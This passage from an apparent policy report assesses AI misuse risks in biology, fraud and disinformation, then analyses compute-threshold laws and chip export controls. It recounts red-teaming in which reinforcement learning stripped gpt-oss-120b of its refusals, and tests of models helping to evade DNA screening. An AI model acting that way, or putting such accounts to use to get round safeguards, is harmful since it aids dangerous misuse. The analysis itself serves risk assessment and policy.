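One reason is that experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice what went wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

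The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. In one task, they often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. SecureBio, which develops biology tests for AI, and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. Better models could remove the obstacle of wrong advice fairly quickly.

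Hands-on skill may be a more lasting barrier. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes laboratory work as an apprenticeship in which people learn by watching others and failing repeatedly. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure out a liquid correctly. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video can show movements that text describes poorly.

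Test answers are also marked separately, while a laboratory project fails if any essential step fails. In another essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1%. But if AI made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all seven would rise more than tenfold, to about 8%. The trial showed little sign of such compounding. Its pooled estimate was a 1.3-fold gain for completing all three core tasks, no larger than the gain for a single typical task.

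### How dangerous could OpenAI make its own open model?

A skilled group could train an open-weight model to be more dangerous before using it, which is a worse case than novices using the model as released. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried such training on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with strong AI skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

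The team first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model remained as capable as before. The team then trained it on biology problems with access to web search.

The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model was far behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached the High level.

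The study is unusually informative because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But o3 was a weak standard for comparison, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The team also did not train other developers' open models for harm, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them. And because it tested models rather than people, the study does not show how much a novice would gain.

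One possible safeguard is to reduce the biology data used in training. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources before training gpt-oss, but the model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict. The reduction was apparently too small to make a difference.

### Open models in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on SecureBio's tests. The best models did much better than the experts.

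| Subject of the test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology (text questions only) | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test. Anyone who can download and run a model now has access to this knowledge. Training one is still expensive. Reflection AI used about 10,500 high-end Nvidia chips for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training. Small groups therefore still depend on large developers to release such models.

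Refusals give little protection. Ten of 13 models tested each refused at most 35.9% of a set of high-risk requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Someone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Reflection AI also asked 20 people without a science background to spend five hours planning how to recreate a historical pandemic virus, without any laboratory work. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it had no comparison group working without AI. The one high score also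 matters more than the average suggests, because one capable person could be enough to cause harm. With so few participants, nobody can tell whether that score was due to the model or the person.

The company rated Beam's biological risk as limited largely because other open models could already do as much. OpenAI relied partly on the same comparison for gpt-oss. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also relies partly on it, for a programming model that scored no higher on tests of biological risk than similar open models. This reasoning can be right about each release without limiting the overall danger. If ten developers in turn release a model slightly better than the last, no single release adds much danger, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first.

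### Fraud and disinformation on a home computer

Fraud and disinformation need much less capable models than biological misuse does. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that governments have concentrated on large models and neglected these harms. The paper uses scores for more than 5,000 open models to track the model size needed to reach a given average on six tests. The size needed for a 35% average fell about tenfold in a year.

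That figure refers to the number of parameters, not to training compute. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer uses ten times as much text. The result therefore shows that models are becoming easier to run, but not how fast the compute needed to train them is falling. Puri also acknowledges that some developers tune their models to score well on such tests.

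Puri then estimated the computing needed to repeat several past campaigns with models of up to 30 billion parameters. In one, a 2015 fraud, attackers posing as employees cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. In another, a network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The simulations also covered voice-cloning scams and fake nude images for blackmail. Most of the campaigns could run on a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple computer. Ten of the older chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for all of them.

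A rough calculation suggests that generating the Brexit network's messages would also take little compute. At 100 tokens each, 65,000 messages come to 6.5 million tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. A modern GPU running at 1% of its top speed could do this in two and a half hours, at a rental cost of less than $10.

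Controls on computing power cannot realistically prevent work on this scale. Puri estimates that predicting the shapes of 559 proteins for an ordinary research project takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, more than the whole Brexit campaign would take. So a compute limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop the research.

The simulations measure whether the hardware is sufficient, not whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri cites a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human comparison group. He acknowledges, however, that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns.

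### The cost of running a model

The price of training determines who can create a model, and the price of inference determines how much anyone can do with it. These prices can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer may spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run for years afterwards.

Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth of that for the comparable GPT-4.1 two years later. The text for the Brexit campaign would have cost about $780 with GPT-4 and about $52 with GPT-4.1. Either sum is trivial for an organised group, so the price cut makes little difference to this kind of misuse.

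The falling price of running models matters more for tasks that take many attempts or long chains of reasoning. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 needed about $1,000 of computation for each Firefox exploit. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running a model with a given ability fell by 5× to 10× a year. If that rate continued, a year later the same exploit would cost $100 to $200. An attacker could then try many more targets on the same budget, even if nobody trained a better model.

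Smaller models are also easier to run privately, where no company can monitor their use. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up about 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of some gaming graphics cards.

### Materials, skill and reach

Sceptics reply that access to a model is seldom what holds attackers back. For fraud and disinformation, they are partly right. Puri's simulation of the Ubiquiti fraud assumes that the attackers already control the company email accounts they need. A language model does not supply those accounts, thousands of convincing social media profiles, or a bank account that can receive stolen money. Publishing 65,000 messages is also much easier than changing how people vote. But a model does replace the people who would otherwise have to write to or phone each victim, so it probably helps most with scams that depend on long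 personal conversations.

The reply is stronger for biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and has to carry out many physical steps successfully. The novice trial gave participants a laboratory and materials, yet over 93% failed to complete the core tasks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that most people have no wish to commit mass murder, and that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. The worry is that AI could supply that expertise. No attack of this kind has happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases.

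These obstacles may not last. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Robots could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, though the owners of such laboratories can check what their customers order. Governments can also restrict materials, and the United States recently introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Those controls need testing against AI. In Reflection AI's computer-only test of whether models could help someone evade DNA screening, the best open model averaged 46% of the available marks and Beam 28%. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores don't show that this help would have fooled a real supplier.

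Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future repeat of the novice trial in which AI made participants five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that view, other obstacles would offset much of the effect of better AI, but the increase in risk would still be large.

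## Legal thresholds set in training compute

Testing every AI model for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive, and most models would turn out to be harmless. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have therefore chosen a simple rule that gives extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, to the developer of any model that takes more than a set amount of compute to train. Algorithmic progress makes this rule less reliable each year, because the threshold stays the same while developers can get more capability from that amount of compute.

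### A first filter

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A regulator can check a developer's reported training compute against the hardware. For example, 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% of their top speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. It also warns that governments still rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

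Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best available measure for a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and that the results of that examination, rather than the amount of compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs.

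### The laws and their review clauses

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, track serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, regulators presume that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer can contest the classification, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

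The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a definition rather than a two-way presumption. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, so it knows its status before the run ends.

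Every frontier developer in California must publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and tell the state about risks from its internal use of its models. Fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

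New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue tests. New York adopted them in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which amends its RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted them in SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Both states give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

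| | Compute test | Revenue test for the heavier duties | Official review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | none | whenever necessary |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million | yearly, the first by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million | yearly from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million | yearly, the first by January 2029 |

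The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new act of parliament. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The article sets no date or formula for changes, and the version consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

The reviews in the three states produce only recommendations. California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions still apply to frontier models and developers. New York's new AI office can write rules to carry out the act, but the act does not expressly let it change the compute threshold. In Illinois, the first duties begin in January 2027 and the first report is due two years later. Over those two years, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 9-fold if algorithmic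 progress is 3× a year, or 100-fold if it is 10×.

### Capable models below the threshold

A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 10²⁵/3³, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, three years later if the requirement fell 3× a year, and 10²² FLOP if it fell 10× a year. A developer could then reproduce the capability with about 4% or 0.1% of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

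A threshold covers a capability for longer if the first developer used more compute to reach that capability. If the first training run used *k* times the threshold, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, later developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold after log *k* / log *r* years.

| Compute of the first run | Time covered at 3× a year | Time covered at 10× a year |
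|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times the threshold | 4.2 years | 2 years |

A threshold just below the frontier therefore covers a new capability for only a few months, while a much lower one covers it for years but also applies to many more models.

Models of similar ability have already ended up on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 did at least as well as Meta's Llama model, but its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (37 billion parameters used for each of 14.8 trillion tokens). That is a third of the threshold, while Llama's total is nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for two later Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi K2, are also below the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the American one.

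None of this shows that these models are dangerous. But anyone can download them, and a regulator who looked only at training compute would have no reason to examine them. The European Commission could still classify such a model as a systemic risk because of what it can do, but the American state laws give officials no equivalent power.

California's legislators knew about this gap. They meant the threshold to cover the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, not everyone who could reproduce it later, and they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They recorded in the act that models from such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need further laws.

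### Ordinary models above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows 5× a year. At that rate it grows 125-fold in three years, so a compute threshold that only the largest run could reach in 2023 would be about two orders of magnitude below the frontier in 2026.

Cheaper chips also let smaller companies train models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Scharre estimates that the computation used to train GPT-4, which exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, cost $50 million in 2022. If hardware price performance improves 1.4× a year, the same computation would cost about $13 million in 2026. One four-week stage of Reflection AI's training of Beam used about 10²⁵ FLOP, at 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month, yet Beam trailed the best open models on most of Reflection's biology comparisons.

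*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and that none was known to have used more than 10²⁶. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals). It also forecasts that the number of models crossing each threshold will rise every year.

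The count above 10²⁵ has to grow from 20 models by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year to reach that range. Steady growth at those rates would give roughly 45 to 80 models at the end of 2026. The count grew slightly faster than that in the first half of 2025. Any count is uncertain, though, because leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and part of an increase may come from researchers finding models they had missed.

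These models are ordinary only compared with the frontier, and a capability that was dangerous in 2023 is at least as dangerous when a hundred companies have it. The growing number of models therefore strengthens the case for raising the threshold only if the law is meant to apply only to the leaders, or if regulators cannot oversee so many developers.

The AI Act's threshold is meant mainly to identify the leading models. The Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. This would spare many companies the obligations that come with crossing it, but it would also leave more of the efficient models below the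 threshold.

### What the total leaves out

Some ways to improve a model add little or nothing to its official training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several, including fine-tuning, distillation and extra computation at inference, and propose ways for lawmakers to account for them.

The largest gap in training-compute thresholds is that they omit extra computation at inference, which can improve results without more training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared threshold rules in Europe, Britain and the United States and found that none attached duties to inference. The three state laws don't count inference compute either.

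Lawmakers can't fix this just by adding inference compute to the total. Users decide how long a model runs, mostly after its release, and a harmless but popular chatbot may use far more compute in a month than its training took. It would be better to test models with a realistic amount of inference. The results can change a lot with that amount, as Lyptus found in its cyber tests.

The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually takes so little that it hardly changes the total, even when it removes a model's safeguards. California's definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much compute the person has used or intends to use, so someone who briefly fine-tunes a downloaded model would probably not qualify.

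In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher model need not appear in the student's total. European guidelines partly address this by having regulators include the compute used to create the original model when they decide whether a distilled or compressed model counts as general-purpose AI, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. This is straightforward when a company shrinks its own model, but much harder when a developer trains on answers from another company's model, because the developer and the regulator may not know how much compute that company used.

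The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The 2026 amendment dropped that clause.

### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

The AI researcher Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter adds that a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it without making their models safer.

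Hooker's criticism and Heim and Koessler's defence are partly about different uses of the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, so they want to use it only as a first filter. But a first filter also has to be right about the models it lets through, because nobody may look at them again. Examining a harmless model wastes some of a regulator's work, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model that was released without examination.

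Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained most of the performance of the best models, which supports using it to identify the companies likely to reach new capabilities first. But they also found wide differences in efficiency among smaller models, so low training compute is a poor guide to what such a model can do. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest for efficient developers behind the frontier, the same developers that algorithmic progress helps to catch up.

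Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful as a preliminary screen but not enough on their own, which is a fair reading of the evidence. A regulator therefore needs some other reason to examine models below the threshold. The European law provides one, but the American laws do not.

### Lowering the number

To keep covering models with a given capability, a government would have to lower its threshold as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability fell. The table converts several thresholds into numbers of data-centre GPUs, assuming 10²¹ FLOP per GPU per month.

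| Threshold | GPUs needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 100,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 |
| 4 × 10²³ FLOP | about 400 |
| 10²² FLOP | about 10 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers a few of the world's richest companies. A threshold of 4 × 10²³ would also cover start-ups and some universities, and one of 10²² would cover almost any group that can rent a few machines. Most of these developers would be doing harmless work, and regulators would have trouble finding them all. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute controls, partly to protect privacy. Governments could reduce the burden by asking small developers only for a brief notification, but then they would learn little about what the models can do.

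Whoever sets the threshold would also have to choose how fast to lower it. If they assumed algorithmic progress of 3× a year when the true rate was 10×, the threshold would be about 37 times too high after three years. If they assumed 10× when the true rate was 3×, it would be about 37 times too low and would cover many developers unnecessarily.

### Tying the threshold to the frontier or to past models

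Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example as a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule like this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a manageable and fairly stable number. The main practical problem is that companies keep their largest runs secret. A developer also couldn't be sure of its legal position, since a rival's larger run could raise the threshold.

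A threshold tied to the frontier would stop covering a given capability sooner than a fixed one. If a capability first appears in the largest run, the threshold rises 5× a year, and the compute needed for the capability falls 3× a year, efficient developers can reach it below the threshold after about 10 months, compared with 2.1 years under a fixed threshold. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, they can do so after 7 months instead of a year. A threshold tied to the frontier therefore suits a law about the leading developers but is a poor way to control the spread of what they have already built.

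California once considered tying the definition to a fixed level of performance. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos report that legislators dropped this wording from the final version. The dropped wording would have adjusted automatically to better algorithms, but nobody could have said exactly which models it covered. If algorithmic progress is between 2× and 50× a year, matching that 2024 model would take between about 4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Developers planning training runs in that range would have had to predict benchmark scores before training to know whether the law applied to them.

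### Adding capability tests

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a training-compute threshold, and training compute is much easier to measure than risk.

Tests can catch a dangerous model however little compute it took to train. But a developer can fully test a model only once it exists. Good tests also need experts, money and a convincing link to real harm, and someone still has to decide which of the many new models to test.

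Compute can be one of several criteria for deciding which models to test. Regulators could test every model above a threshold, along with smaller ones that do unusually well on public benchmarks, have many users or come from a developer with a record of efficient training. Article 51 would allow much of this in Europe. For open-weight models, a government institute can run the tests without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. However, if testing starts only after release, the results can warn defenders but can't undo the release.

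Pistillo and Villalobos prefer to adjust the compute figure itself. They would count substantial fine-tuning and give extra weight to methods that reuse an existing model or rely on more inference. This would close some of the gaps while keeping a rule that developers can apply in advance, but the calculation would be more complicated and depend on uncertain conversion factors. They acknowledge that the available estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings.

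### Regulating developers

A law can also apply to a company based on its size or total research activity, regardless of how much compute any one model used. This helps when the final training run is a small part of the work, as it reportedly was at OpenAI in 2024. Duties on the whole company could cover experiments, internal models and security, as well as products trained with more than a certain number of operations.

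The American state laws only partly take this approach. A company with $500 million in revenue has the heavier duties only if it also trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company efficient enough to stay below that number is exempt from them, however large it is. New York originally defined large developers as those that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test.

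A revenue threshold exempts small companies, and revenue is easy to check and known before training starts. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it has many customers. Total spending on AI research would be a better guide, although companies would have to disclose more and regulators would have to decide which costs count. Neither measure would cover a small group that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

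Ansari proposes regulating use as well. Companies that host models could check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and cut off access. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 such measures he reviewed. But monitoring people's requests intrudes on their privacy far more than counting the compute in a training run. Ansari rated none of the measures as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. His ratings cover commercial hosting, so they don't apply to someone running a downloaded model at home.

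## Export controls on chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips away from a rival country's developers, whereas compute thresholds regulate what developers do with the chips they have. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, on the assumption that a developer with too few chips can't build the best models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which matched leading American models on many tests and took far less computing power to train than Meta's comparable model. Some commentators concluded that efficient algorithms had made the controls ineffective.

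### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips, to comply with the first American export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's run with the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B on a better chip, the H100.

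Dividing each model's training compute by its chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip for both companies, so DeepSeek saved chip time almost entirely by needing fewer operations. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. A scheduling method called DualPipe let chips calculate while they exchanged data, so they spent little time waiting for slow links. DeepSeek also compressed the data the model stores about text it has already processed, which saves memory, mainly when the finished model is running.

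DeepSeek's training run cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips, and DeepSeek states that it also leaves out earlier research and test runs. Post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the total, but in that stage DeepSeek copied reasoning skills from one of its R1 models, whose training the figure doesn't include.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, though he could not confirm the number. He values them at about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 model would have cost about $41 million. If all 50,000 had been as fast as an H800, they could have finished the V3 run in 56 hours, so the run would have used a small part of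 the company's computing capacity.

The United States did not ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, and Amodei thinks the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 probably shipped before then. If so, V3 is weak evidence about how well the later, stricter rules work.

### Did the controls fail?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* cautiously argues that V3 exposed the limits of the policy, and that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop a targeted country from improving its models or getting close to the frontier. A stronger version of the argument is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient than they would otherwise have been, which would mean the policy created the skills that now weaken it.

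DualPipe fits this stronger version, because hiding communication time is especially useful on a chip with slow links. The rest of the saving fits it less well, because using fewer parameters for each token reduces the cost on any chip. Even a company with unlimited hardware would want that saving, to train a better model. Amodei doubts that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

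Amodei also argues that V3's low cost was normal given the rate of algorithmic progress, which he estimated at about 4× a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models he compared it with, and he judged it about 2× worse on the same curve, so a cost about 8× lower would have been on trend. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a drop no larger than the trend implies. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check this comparison properly because he has not published the exact cost. But it agrees with the published estimates of algorithmic progress, most of which are at least 3× a year.

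### Why the side with more chips still gains

Amodei thinks efficiency strengthens the case for controls, because of what Pilz, Heim and Brown call the performance effect. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps its tenfold advantage when both adopt a better method, and he expects both to put the savings into better models rather than buy fewer chips. The advantage could be greater for improvements that work only at large scale.

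By the same reasoning, the controls delay China less when algorithmic progress is faster, even if the American advantage in compute stays the same. Suppose the largest American training runs use a little over five times as much compute as the largest Chinese ones, which is the ratio between the two countries' shares of high-end AI compute. If both countries use equally good methods, the calculation used for defenders' preparation time puts China about 18 months behind when algorithmic progress is 3× a year, or about 9 months behind at 10×. Halving China's supply again would add about 8 months at the slower rate and under 4 at the faster one.

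Amodei wanted export controls to prevent China from getting the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful models of 2026 and 2027 would need. He did not expect the controls to keep out every advanced chip. He argued that a country can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

Besides the final training run, companies also need chips for experiments, failed training runs, and serving customers. A developer with efficient methods but few chips might produce one excellent model and still run fewer experiments for the next one, or serve fewer customers, than a developer with more chips.

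### The gap between American and Chinese models in 2026

If efficiency can make up for missing chips, Chinese models should catch up even while American companies have far more hardware. If Amodei is right, they should fall further behind as American clusters grow faster. He predicted in 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese clusters would "grow greatly" in the next generation.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has found Chinese models behind each time:

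| Chinese model | When CAISI tested it or the developer released it | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | best Chinese model at release, behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | similar to an American model released 6 months earlier |

At the start of 2025, Amodei had estimated that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind. His estimate and CAISI's use different methods, but together they suggest that the delay changed little in a year and a half. This is some evidence against both predictions, because Chinese developers neither closed the gap nor fell much further behind.

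Other comparisons seem to show Chinese developers almost level with American ones. In October 2026 the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that they trailed by 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the figure is based on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The firm's analyst credited Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to available hardware, and thought this could weaken the effect of American restrictions.

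A small difference in test scores can conceal a large difference in ability, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
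| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so their scores there can't differ much. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the American models. The gap in cyber capability can be as large. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

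Rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November the best Chinese model on that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, and suggests that the delay could reach nine months. The wider gap can't yet be attributed to a shortage of chips, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' positions, and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

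Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington still say China is catching up, although a year of evaluations has shown its models behind. She attributes this partly to the shock of DeepSeek's success. The lag has stayed at roughly six to nine months on most broad measures, and this stability is more useful for thinking about chip controls.

### How Chinese companies got their computing power

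The stable delay is weaker evidence about strict controls than it seems, because Chinese developers that could not lawfully buy the best chips got more computing power by renting them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

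Some developers may also have used chips that Nvidia could not sell to China at all. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. American officials had already made this claim about DeepSeek and Moonshot. The patterns can't show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. But if the study is right, some of the models' apparent algorithmic efficiency came from access to good hardware, and the problem with the controls was weak enforcement.

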